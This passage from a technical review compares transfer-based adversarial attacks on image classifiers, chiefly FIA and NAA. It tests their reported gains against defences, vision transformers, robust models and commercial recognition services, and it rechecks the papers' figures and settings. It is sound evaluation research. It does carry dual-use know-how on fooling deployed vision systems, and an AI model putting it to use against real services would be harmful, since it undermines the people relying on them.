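The additions don't help every feature-level attack. With ResNet-v2-152 as the local model, they lowered FDA's success rate on Inception-v3 from 83.9% to 64.7% and NRDM's from 73.6% to 60.6%, but raised FIA's from 83.0% to 90.0%.

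FIA also became less effective from VGG-16 when Wang and colleagues added PIM, TIM and DIM together. Its success rate against the adversarially trained Inception-v3 fell from 87.8% to 74.7%, and its rates against the other four adversarially trained targets fell too. From Inception-v3, the same additions raised FIA's success rate against all five targets, by 4 to 27 percentage points.

The results for the momentum method, MI-FGSM, suggest that FIA's weights did not cause its drop. With all three additions, MI-FGSM's success rate from VGG-16 to the same target fell from 64.3% to 51.0%, almost exactly as many points as FIA lost. Used alone, DIM raised the rate to 69.9%, while TIM lowered it to 52.8% and PIM to 51.9%. Wang and colleagues also removed momentum from PIM for adversarially trained targets, as PIM's developers recommend, which may explain part of the drop with PIM. Since only DIM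 helped MI-FGSM, FIA might have done better with DIM alone than with all three. A tester should try each addition separately on the validation models, because a combination that works for one local model may not work for another.

### Changing backpropagation

Some methods leave the image and the loss alone and change how the attacker computes gradients through the local model.

SGM applies to networks with residual units, in which a skip connection adds the input of a branch of layers to the branch's output. The attacker multiplies the gradient through each branch by a factor such as 0.5, which would reduce the gradient along a path through three branches to an eighth of its original size. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so SGM can't be used with it.

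LinBP and BPA change the backward pass through the ReLU function, which blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. LinBP lets the gradient through some of the ReLUs unchanged. BPA replaces the ReLU's derivative with that of a smoother function and smooths the gradient of max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small region. None of the three methods changes the network's predictions.

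The 2026 benchmark ran each of these methods separately on ResNet-50, using the output loss. FIA and NAA are included for comparison, and the figures are success rates in percent:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| DIM | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| TIM | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| PIM | 74.9 | 57.9 | 16.3 |
| SGM | 73.2 | 45.9 | 18.9 |
| LinBP | 87.7 | 47.5 | 18.9 |
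| BPA | 96.9 | 84.9 | 41.4 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 |

BPA, which doesn't attack a middle layer, did much better than FIA or NAA on all three targets. Wang and colleagues caution against direct comparisons between categories, because an attacker can use methods from several categories at once. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing separately how well they combine.

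Luo and colleagues ran such a test on ResNet-50 by adding SGM, LinBP and BPA to the feature-level attacks. NAA had been the strongest of the older attacks in most of their tests, but it became less effective than the others in these combinations. SAFER was usually best, but its average lead over the next attack was only 2.1 points with SGM, 0.7 with LinBP and 2.4 with BPA.

LinBP's changed gradients might interfere with NAA's attributions. Suppose the output is $\max(0, a - 0.5)$ and $a$ rises steadily from 0 on the black image to 1 on the clean one. The output rises by 0.5, and averaging the true gradient along the path gives a matching attribution of 0.5. With LinBP the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the attribution is 1 and completeness fails. This would matter only if Luo and colleagues also used the changed gradients to compute the weights, and they don't say whether they did.

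The local model may also have contributed to NAA's decline. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the local model, NAA trailed FIA by almost 10 points on VGG-16 even without changes to backpropagation. Luo and colleagues' main results, in which NAA usually beat FIA, don't include ResNet-50. Running the plain attacks on ResNet-50 with their code would show how much of the decline the combination caused.

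### Attacking several models at once

In an ensemble attack, the attacker makes each adversarial example on several local models at once by averaging their outputs or losses. A perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one network's peculiarities. Success on any model in the ensemble is white-box success, because all of them are local models.

The scale of a weighted-neuron loss makes no difference when an attack uses a single model, but it matters when the attack averages gradients from several. If one model's pixel gradient is ten times as large as another's, it will determine nearly every sign in the averaged step. Dividing each model's gradient by its own size before averaging prevents this.

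Wang and colleagues ran FIA on ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and VGG-19 together and reached success rates of 75.8% to 90.9% on the five adversarially trained targets. These rates were only 2.4 to 5.0 points higher than with VGG-16 alone, and the attack took roughly four times as many gradient computations. Adding momentum raised the success rate more, by 6 to 9 points.

Luo and colleagues used an ensemble of Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-152, without VGG-16. FIA's success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 was 83.7% with the ensemble, a few points above its best result from any one of the three models, but 94.3% with VGG-16 alone. The gap was much larger on Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub>, at 60.9% for the ensemble and 91.8% for VGG-16. A tester should therefore compare an ensemble with the best single local model available, including models outside the ensemble.

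## Target models on which the gains shrink or persist

Most of the targets so far have been convolutional networks, like the local models. Luo and colleagues also used Inception-v3 to attack vision transformers and defended classifiers, and success rates were much lower on most of these targets. NAA's lead over FIA grew on some of them and nearly vanished on others.

### Vision transformers

These are the success rates, in percent, of attacks from Inception-v3 on five transformers:

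| Tested model | MI-FGSM | FIA | RPA | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiT-B | 17.0 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| CaiT-S | 13.9 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| DeiT-B | 13.0 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| Visformer-S | 20.1 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Swin-T | 20.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 59.0 |

On the transformers, FIA gains 20 to 31 points over momentum, compared with 41 points on Inception-v4 in the same paper. Its relative gain is slightly larger on the transformers, though, where it multiplies momentum's success rate by 2.2 to 2.7, versus about 2 on Inception-v4.

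FIA's gain in points is largest on Visformer-S and Swin-T. Visformer combines convolutions with attention, and Swin limits attention to small windows of the image. Both are somewhat closer to a convolutional network than the other three models, which may be why the attack transfers better to them.

NAA leads FIA by 3.2 to 6.8 points on the transformers. On the four unseen ordinary convolutional targets in the same paper, the results range from a 1.3-point lead for FIA to a 2.3-point lead for NAA, so the choice of weights seems to matter more on the transformers. But part of NAA's lead there could come from FIA's drop probability, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.1 for transformers, a value originally tuned on adversarially trained convolutional networks.

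In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the local model, NAA also beat FIA on ViT, but FIA did slightly worse than momentum. NAA therefore beats FIA on transformers with both local models, while FIA beats momentum with only one of them.

### Defences that clean the image

Many defences process an image before classifying it, so the defended system returns $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the processing step and $f$ is the classifier. An attack can fail because $g$ removes the perturbation or because $f$ is robust to it, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

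Luo and colleagues tested eight defences, again from Inception-v3:

| Defence | Method | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | learned denoiser | 5.1 | 10.5 | 22.0 | 24.1 |
| R&P | random resizing and padding | 7.9 | 19.3 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| NIPS-r3 | rotation, shear and shift, then several adversarially trained networks | 10.7 | 28.0 | 43.0 | 44.8 |
| JPEG | compression | 29.6 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
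| Bit-Red | fewer colour levels, smoothing | 23.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 49.7 |
| FD | modified JPEG compression | 39.5 | 62.3 | 58.8 | 64.2 |
| RS | randomized smoothing | 28.9 | 32.7 | 33.6 | 35.3 |
| NRP | learned purifier | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

NAA leads FIA by 5.8 points on average, but almost 90% of that lead comes from HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3. NAA leads by less than 3 points on JPEG and Bit-Red, and it trails FIA by 3.5 points on FD.

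The classifier that receives the cleaned images may explain some of this. NIPS-r3 uses adversarially trained networks, on which NAA tends to beat FIA anyway. The R&P figures are also close to those for IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub> without any cleaning, where the success rates were 7.7% for momentum, 23.5% for FIA and 30.2% for NAA. Luo and colleagues don't name the classifier they used with R&P. If it was this network, resizing and padding changed the success rates by only a few points, and nearly half of NAA's 14-point lead over FIA on R&P was already present without them.

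*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids this ambiguity by using the same ordinary ResNet-50 as $f$ for every purification defence, so differences between the defences come from the cleaning step $g$. Also attacking $f$ without $g$ would show how much the cleaning contributes.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences and added the transformations DIM and PIM to every attack. The local model was again Inception-v3:

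| Defence | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA | NAA's lead over FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&P | 22.4 | 36.4 | 46.8 | 10.4 |
| NIPS-r3 | 28.8 | 51.2 | 62.9 | 11.7 |
| FD | 62.5 | 76.7 | 83.2 | 6.5 |
| ComDefend (compression) | 59.5 | 74.3 | 80.9 | 6.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | 31.4 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 2.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 42.6 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 1.9 |
| Fast adversarial training | 33.6 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 1.6 |
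| Average | 40.1 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 5.9 |

NAA leads by an average of 8.8 points on the first four defences and 1.8 points on the last three. NRDM and FDA averaged 33.1% and 30.6%, below momentum alone, so attacking a middle layer with poor weights or no weights doesn't help against these defences.

Against FD, NAA leads FIA by 6.5 points in one paper and trails it by 3.5 in the other. Zhang and colleagues added DIM and PIM and don't state FIA's drop probability. Luo and colleagues used a drop probability of 0.1 for defended models. Either difference might explain the reversal, so the evidence doesn't show which weighting works better against FD.

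### Randomized smoothing

A classifier with randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, labels each copy and returns the most common label. This comes with a mathematical guarantee that the label stays the same for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.999$, the radius is about 1.5.

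The attacks described here are far outside that radius. If an attacker moves all 268,203 values of an image by 16/255, the perturbation has a length of

$$\frac{16}{255} \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32 .$$

An attack at this budget can therefore succeed without contradicting the guarantee, and any resistance to it is only an experimental finding.

Even so, the resistance is considerable, probably because the noise masks the perturbation. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise's standard deviation is eight times the most an attack may change a pixel value. In Luo and colleagues' test, only 6.4 points separate the weakest attack from the strongest. NAA leads FIA by 0.9 points, or nine images in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

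Many of these errors may not come from the attacks. Training and testing with heavy noise usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the success rate includes those mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the weakest attacks, FDA and NRDM, both scored about 28%. Suppose the smoothed classifier in Luo and colleagues' test mislabels 27% of clean images, and that the attacks correct none of these errors. Momentum would then have caused new errors on 1.9% of the images, FIA on 5.7% and NAA on 6.6%. FIA's weights would still have tripled the number of new errors compared with momentum, while NAA would have added little to FIA's result. Measuring the classifier's error rate on clean images would show how close the 27% assumption is.

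### Why the ensemble-trained Inception models are a weak test

NAA's largest leads over FIA in its original paper were on the ensemble-trained Inception models. These models are a poor stand-in for current defences.

One reason is how developers train them. Many of the training examples come from simple attacks on other networks with fixed parameters, so they don't change as the classifier learns. In the stronger standard form of adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the classifier itself, using several gradient steps against its current parameters. The training problem is

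$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big] ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The classifier therefore has to resist attacks that adapt to it.

Recent attacks also defeat the ensemble-trained models easily. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* tests FRO, an attack that averages gradients over 21 transformed copies of the image and uses no neuron weights. From Inception-v3, FRO fooled three ensemble-trained models on 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of the images. Against randomized smoothing it reached only 35.8%, almost the same as SAFER. A new weighting that raises success on the ensemble-trained models from 40% to 50% is still far less effective than FRO, and its gain may not carry over to a stronger defence such as randomized smoothing.

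### Stronger adversarial training

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested popular black-box attacks on models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, most of which use the target's gradients. RobustBench's perturbation budget for ImageNet is 4/255, a quarter of the usual budget in transfer tests.

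The first comparison was between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 images and nine transfer attacks. All the attacks used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the local model. LGV, which collects several versions of the local model during extra training, succeeded on 90.1% of the images against the ordinary network and 2.9% against the adversarially trained one. Momentum alone succeeded on 1.7% against the adversarially trained network.

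Djilani and colleagues also tried more attack steps. They apparently used a budget of 16, since the success rates are much higher. At the default number of steps, the nine attacks had success rates between 70.9% and 99.7% on the ordinary ResNet-50, but only between 9.9% and 15.6% on the adversarially trained one. TIM had the second-lowest rate on the ordinary network and the highest on the adversarially trained one, so an attack's rank on ordinary targets can be a poor guide to its rank on robust ones. Running the momentum attack for five times as many steps raised its rate on the adversarially trained network only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

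None of the attacks in this comparison weights neurons. The closest evidence on FIA and NAA is in Zhang and colleagues' table, which includes a target trained with PGD adversarial training. That target comes from the same 2020 collection of adversarially trained ImageNet networks as the ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*. FIA beats the momentum attack by 2.3 points on that target, and NAA beats FIA by 1.9 points.

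The success rates in that column are above 40%, while momentum reached 10.5% in *RobustBlack*. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two papers count success. Djilani and colleagues count an image only if the attack changes the model's prediction, whereas Zhang and colleagues count every image the model gets wrong under attack. If their target mislabels 40% of the clean images and the attacks correct none of those errors, momentum would fool it on 4.3% of the images it otherwise gets right, FIA on 8.2% and NAA on 11.3%. The weights would then still help a lot in relative terms, but even NAA would fail on nearly nine in ten of those images.

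The best defences in *RobustBlack* make attacks even harder to compare, because so few succeed. Against a robust Swin-L, a transformer with 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, no pure transfer attack from an ordinary local model had a success rate above 1.2% at a budget of 4. That is 12 images in a test of 1,000, so even a weighting that doubled the success rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

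Although it ranks second on the RobustBench leaderboard, one model was fooled by several attacks more often than older models with standard adversarial training were. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the ordinary network, which resembles the local models that attackers use. Models that withstood AutoAttack better also tended to withstand black-box attacks better, but this exception shows that highly ranked models still need to be tested against transfer attacks.

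Larger models were not reliably more robust. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L resisted AutoAttack slightly better than the smaller versions with the same kind of training, but they resisted the black-box attacks no better.

### Robust local models against robust targets

An ordinary local model may be a bad choice for attacking a robust target, however the attack weights neurons. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary local model with an adversarially trained one, success on robust targets rose by 6.4 points on average. The success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly alters the local model's skip connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on the robust Swin-L. On an ordinary ResNet-50, switching to the adversarially trained local model lowered success by 35 points on average.

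They also measured gradient similarity on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust local models than to those of ordinary local models, even when the architectures were very different.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) make a broader claim in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers and found that attacks made on the adversarially trained models transferred better than attacks made on the standard ones. The mix of targets could reconcile this with *RobustBlack* only if fewer than about 15% of them were ordinary, because a robust local model gains 6.4 points on robust targets and loses 35.2 on ordinary ones. The strength of the adversarial training may also explain the difference. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that training with a small budget improved a local model and training with a large budget made it worse,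 and Djilani and colleagues chose very robust models.

Once the local model has a defence, making it more robust doesn't seem to improve transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and uses models from different parts of the ranking as local models. Across nine attacks, the local model's accuracy under AutoAttack was not a significant factor in transfer to the other defended models. This result is compatible with *RobustBlack*, which compares defended local models with undefended ones.

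The choice of local model can also make a very simple attack look strong. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD with a robust Swin-B as the local model, and without momentum or neuron weights, averaged 78.5% over four targets at a budget of 16. A claim that weights help against robust targets therefore requires a comparison with an unweighted attack from a robust local model.

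FIA and NAA might gain less when the local model is adversarially trained. Averaging helps partly because an ordinary network's raw gradients are noisy, but adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so a single gradient may already give good weights. However, the weights would come from features that robust networks use, which might transfer better to other robust networks. One could test this by running momentum, raw-gradient weights, FIA and NAA on the same robust local model, choosing the layer on separate validation models. If all three weighted attacks beat momentum by the same amount, averaging would add nothing to the benefit of weighting.

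### Commercial recognition services

A commercial service differs from a laboratory target in its training data, its labels and probably its architecture. In 2022, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested four services with adversarial examples made on local ResNet models from 200 photographs in ten categories. The misclassification rates, averaged over all attack settings, were 23.2% on Google Cloud Vision, 19.3% on Baidu Cloud, 7.1% on AWS Rekognition and 6.4% on Aliyun. For gender classification, which Google didn't offer, the averages ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

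These figures depend on what counts as a mistake. A service might label a photograph of a baseball "sports" and return several other labels. The researchers therefore listed acceptable labels by hand and ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two. They warn against using the results to rank the services. The services may also have changed since 2022.

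As in the laboratory, untargeted attack methods worked better than targeted ones, and single-step attacks transferred better than their iterated versions. VGG's advantage as a local model did not carry over. The choice of service explained about 64% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the attack method explained about 24 percentage points more. The study tested no feature-level attacks, so it doesn't show whether FIA's or NAA's gains carry over to these services.

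It does show that an equal budget per pixel may not make a comparison fair. Misclassification correlated above 0.8 with the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel value. If one attack with a budget of 16 moves every pixel value to the limit and another with the same budget moves only half of them, the second perturbation is 71% as long as the first. FIA and momentum use the same update rule, but their perturbations may still differ in length because a pixel value that changes direction during the attack may end up short of the limit. A comparison of weightings should therefore report the average perturbation length as well as the budget.

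Random noise fooled all four services at rates well above the averages for the gradient-based attacks. Patterns that changed every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, caused misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS. The researchers drew new patterns until one fooled the local model or they had tried 1,000, so the patterns were partly selected for fooling that model. Still, a large share of the errors on these services may have come from the amount of noise rather than from damage to features they share with the local model. A test of neuron-weighting attacks on such services therefore needs a control with random noise of the same norm.

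*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) is more optimistic about attackers' chances. It claims "a high success rate" on Google Cloud Vision for its own attack, DRA, with ResNet-50 as the local model. The claim comes from the attack's developers, and they too had to decide which of Google's labels to count as equivalent to ImageNet's.

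### What a defender can measure

Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that a defender can't feasibly test every local model an attacker might use. They recommend testing a small, varied set instead. Some models should be similar to the defender's classifier, because their attacks are more likely to transfer, and others should be dissimilar, to find weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

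They measure similarity with CKA. The defender runs the same images through two networks and, for each network, builds a matrix of how similar its activations are for every pair of images. With $K$ and $L$ for the two matrices, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K) \, \mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}} ,$$

where HSIC measures how strongly the two patterns of similarity depend on each other. The score runs from 0 to 1. An outside attacker usually can't compute it, because it requires the target's activations, but a defender can.

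Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two local models, preferably five or more, with at least one from a similar group and one from a dissimilar group. They suggest a score of at least 0.55 for the similar group and at most 0.35 for the dissimilar one. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so a defender may find few candidates for either group. After testing, the defender would use regression to estimate the risk from the results.

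Their paper proposes this procedure without testing it. It cites earlier work in which CKA helped to predict the success of black-box attacks, but the procedure still needs to be tested against an equal number of local models chosen at random, to see whether it finds more weaknesses. *RobustBlack* also suggests that if the defender's classifier is adversarially trained, at least one of the local models should be too, whatever its CKA score.

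When combining results from several local models, the defender should report both the average success rate and the share of images on which at least one attack works, because the average doesn't show how much the successes overlap. Suppose attacks from each of five local models fool the classifier on 30% of the images. If they all succeed on the same images, an attacker who tries all five still gets 30%. If their successes are independent, at least one works on $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, of the images.

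The same set of local models could show how the value of attribution changes with their similarity to the target. For each local model, the tester would run momentum, FIA and NAA on the same images and plot the differences in success against the CKA score. Ordinary and adversarially trained local models should have separate plots, because an effect of training could otherwise look like an effect of similarity.

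## Checking whether a reported gain is real

The claim that NAA transfers better than FIA is a good test case for the usual checks, because later papers report new runs of both attacks. How far NAA leads, and sometimes whether it leads at all, depends on FIA's settings, the local model and the way the results are averaged.

### The rival's settings

With Inception-v3 as the local model, Zhang and colleagues found that NAA led FIA by 14.4, 13.8 and 11.5 points on the three ensemble-trained targets. In 2025 Luo and colleagues reran both attacks with FIA's drop probability at 0.1, the value its developers recommend for hardened targets. NAA's lead fell to 6.6, 6.6 and 6.7 points. These are the success rates in percent:

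| Tested model | FIA, 2022 run | FIA, 2025 rerun | NAA, 2022 run | NAA, 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> | 36.1 | 43.3 | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Inc-v3<sub>ens4</sub> | 37.0 | 43.6 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub> | 20.0 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 30.2 |

Nearly 90% of the fall in NAA's lead came from higher scores for FIA. NAA's own scores hardly changed.

The two papers also used different images. MI-FGSM has no drop probability, so comparing its results between the papers gives an idea of how much the images matter. Both papers report MI-FGSM attacks crafted on Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-152, and the success rates differ by at most 1.5 points on the unseen targets they share. The images are therefore unlikely to explain why FIA gained about 7 points on two of the targets.

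Neither Zhang and colleagues' paper nor the README published with their code gives the drop probability for FIA. In the README, they credit Wang and colleagues' FIA code, whose example command uses the setting for ordinary targets. They could easily have reused that command for every target by mistake, though there is no direct evidence that they did. Running FIA with Inception-v3 as the source model and a drop probability of 0.3 would test this explanation. Success rates of about 36%, 37% and 20% on the three targets would be strong evidence for it.

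NAA uses the same settings for ordinary and hardened targets, so it is arguably fair to hold FIA to a single setting too. In that case, the tester should choose FIA's setting using validation models of both kinds, rather than keep one that suits only ordinary models.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as its settings. Luo and colleagues compare their attack, SAFER, mainly with NAA, which they describe as the best of the older attacks. When adversarial examples are crafted on Inception-v3, SAFER leads NAA by an average of 5.2 points on the four unseen, normally trained targets. But RPA beats NAA on all four, and SAFER's average lead over RPA is only 2.5 points. On the ensemble-trained targets, NAA is stronger than RPA, and SAFER leads NAA by about one point.

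### Other local models

The two papers share three local models, and each has one that the other lacks. These are NAA's average leads over FIA, in percentage points:

| Local model | Ordinary targets, 2022 | Ordinary targets, 2025 | Ensemble-trained targets, 2022 | Ensemble-trained targets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
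| ResNet-152 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1.7 | – | 11.2 | – |
| VGG-16 | – | −2.4 | – | −2.2 |

(The ordinary averages leave out VGG-16 as a target, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.)

On the ensemble-trained targets, NAA's lead over FIA falls by 40 to 50% for all three shared local models. When the local model is Inception-v4 or ResNet-152, part of the fall comes from NAA itself scoring up to 3.7 points lower, which FIA's drop probability can't explain.

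When VGG-16 is the source model, NAA has a lower success rate than FIA on every unseen target. The gaps look small because both attacks succeed so often. On Inception-v4, for instance, FIA reaches 96.7% and NAA 93.4%, so NAA fails twice as often. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Luo and colleagues took their layers from the FIA and NAA papers, and only the FIA paper gives one for VGG-16. Wang and colleagues had chosen that layer based on FIA's results, so NAA might do better at a different one.

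NAA's 6.2-point lead from Inception-v4 is doubtful because FIA, the rival method, got very different results in two runs. Its success rate on Inception-v3 was 84.1% in Zhang and colleagues' run and 75.0% in the rerun, while NAA fell by only 4.2 points and MI-FGSM rose by 1.5. It's odd that FIA did 9 points worse in a third party's rerun than in a paper promoting its successor. When two groups get such different results for a rival, a new method should have to beat the higher one until someone explains the difference.

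A claim that one weighting transfers better than another should specify the local models for which it holds. The evidence so far favors NAA over FIA on four local models (two Inception networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152), but favors FIA on VGG-16, the local model whose attacks transfer best.

### The 2026 benchmark

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by running many attacks under the same conditions. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues (a different group from FIA's developers) published one that covers more than a hundred attacks. They sorted the attacks into six categories, according to whether an attack changes the gradient step, the image, the loss, the local model, or the number of local models, or uses a generator. FIA and NAA are among the attacks that change the loss.

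All the untargeted attacks had the usual budget, and the iterative ones took the usual ten steps. The attacks that change the image or the loss used MI-FGSM's update rule unless they needed a different one. The local model was usually ResNet-50. The targets were three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained model, HGD, randomized smoothing, NRP and DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model.

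These are average success rates, in percent, on the 12 unseen targets, calculated from the individual results. DIM and OPS transform the image and use the usual output loss, and OPS had the highest average in that category.

| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
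| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| RPA | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 45.6 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

NAA and FIA are practically tied overall, but FIA leads by 6.3 points on the convolutional networks and NAA leads by 6.5 points on the transformers. A benchmark with more convolutional targets would have put FIA ahead.

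Wang and colleagues conclude that refinements of FIA's weighting consistently beat FIA. RPA, DANAA and BFA fit that conclusion, but NAA doesn't, since it trails FIA on all three convolutional networks.

They also found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones in the same category, and suspect unfair comparisons in the original papers. For example, VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step with gradients from nearby images, averages 48.8% on the 12 targets. AI-FGTM, which came later and changes the step size and the momentum, averages 31.0%, lower than even plain MI-FGSM. A developer who leaves the strongest earlier attack out of the comparison can easily report a false gain.

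The benchmark isn't entirely independent of the 2025 rerun. Xiaosen Wang, Zhijin Ge and Yuyang Luo worked on both the benchmark and SAFER. If they reused code between the two papers, an error in their version of FIA or NAA could appear in both.

### Do FIA and NAA have suitable settings in the benchmark?

NAA succeeds on only 84.7% of the images against ResNet-50, its own local model, while FIA succeeds on 98.0%. In the papers by Zhang and Luo and their colleagues, NAA's white-box success rate was between 93.0% and 98.3% for every local model, including 98.2% and 97.5% for ResNet-152. A much lower rate on a smaller network of the same family suggests that the chosen layer is unsuitable or another setting is wrong.

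The low white-box rate could also account for NAA's weakness on VGG-16. Dividing the success rate on VGG-16 by the white-box rate gives 72.7% for both NAA and FIA. The ratio is slightly higher for NAA on the other two convolutional networks. NAA may therefore transfer about as well as FIA on images that fool the local model. This is only suggestive, because images can fool the target without fooling the local model, and the published totals don't show how many did.

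FIA's results look odd as well. RPA differs from FIA mainly in masking patches instead of single pixels, and in Luo and colleagues' rerun from ResNet-152, RPA led by 0.5 to 3.6 points. In the benchmark, it leads by 14.6 points on VGG-16 and 36.1 on Inception-v3. A difference in the layers used, or a poor setting for one attack, is a more likely cause of these larger gaps than the masks alone. Image size and the local model can't explain them, since both were the same for the two attacks.

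Wang and colleagues put the detailed settings in their published code, TransferAttack, not in the paper. Before relying on these results, a tester should check the code for the layer used for FIA, NAA and RPA, along with NAA's number of steps, its baseline image and the output whose gradient it takes. The tester could then do most of the remaining checking with two short experiments.

1. Run the benchmark's version of NAA from Inception-v3 at Mixed_5b, with images of 299 by 299 pixels and the original network weights. If it succeeds on about 85% of the images against Inception-v4, as in the original paper, the implementation is probably sound.

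2. Run FIA, NAA and RPA on ResNet-50 at the end of each of its four stages, and choose a layer for each attack on separate validation models. If NAA's white-box rate rises above 95% and its transfer improves, the benchmark's setting was the problem. If NAA stays where it is at every layer, ResNet-50 really is a bad local model for it.

Until someone does this, the benchmark is better evidence that FIA and NAA are sensitive to their setup than that either weighting is poor. But faulty settings would normally lower an attack's score, so the high success rates of BFA, P2FA and OPS are a lower bound on what a transfer attack from ResNet-50 can achieve.

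### Recomputing the averages

The benchmark also reports an average for each attack, and NAA's (40.5%) is 1.9 points higher than FIA's (38.6%). But FIA's 13 individual results average 41.0%, so FIA should be 0.4 points ahead. Both averages include ResNet-50, the local model. Without it, NAA leads again, by 0.6 points.

| Average | FIA | NAA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 38.6 | 40.5 | NAA by 1.9 |
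| Recomputed, 13 models | 41.0 | 40.6 | FIA by 0.4 |
| Recomputed, 12 unseen targets | 36.2 | 36.9 | NAA by 0.6 |

DANAA's printed average, like FIA's, doesn't match its row. The printed figure is 56.6%, but the results in the row average 55.1%. The mistake could be in the individual results instead of the average, but no single wrong digit could explain FIA's mismatch, because its results would have to be about 31 points too high in total for the printed average to be right.

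The NAA paper has a similar discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues report that NAA beats its rivals by an average of 10.7 points when every attack also uses DIM and PIM. In their table, NAA's average lead over FIA across the 32 pairs of a local model and an unseen target is 8.3 points. The lead falls to 7.7 points without NAA's 87.9% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which looks like a misprint.

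Including the local model can distort an average in either direction. In the benchmark, it made NAA look worse. Luo and colleagues report that SAFER leads NAA by an average of 3.1 points when the attacks are crafted on Inception-v3, but that average includes Inception-v3 itself, where the two attacks are nearly equal. On the seven unseen targets alone, SAFER leads by 3.4 points.

Mistakes on clean images also distort averages over defended targets. On the benchmark's adversarially trained model, I-FGSM succeeds on 39.7% of the images, NAA on 40.3%, MI-FGSM on 40.6% and FIA on 41.1%. If the model already mislabels about 39% of the clean images, each attack adds only roughly one or two points. Including such a target in the average raises every attack's score by a similar amount, which makes the relative differences between attacks look smaller. Subtracting the clean error rate before averaging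 would avoid this, if the tester publishes that rate.

### How much could be chance?

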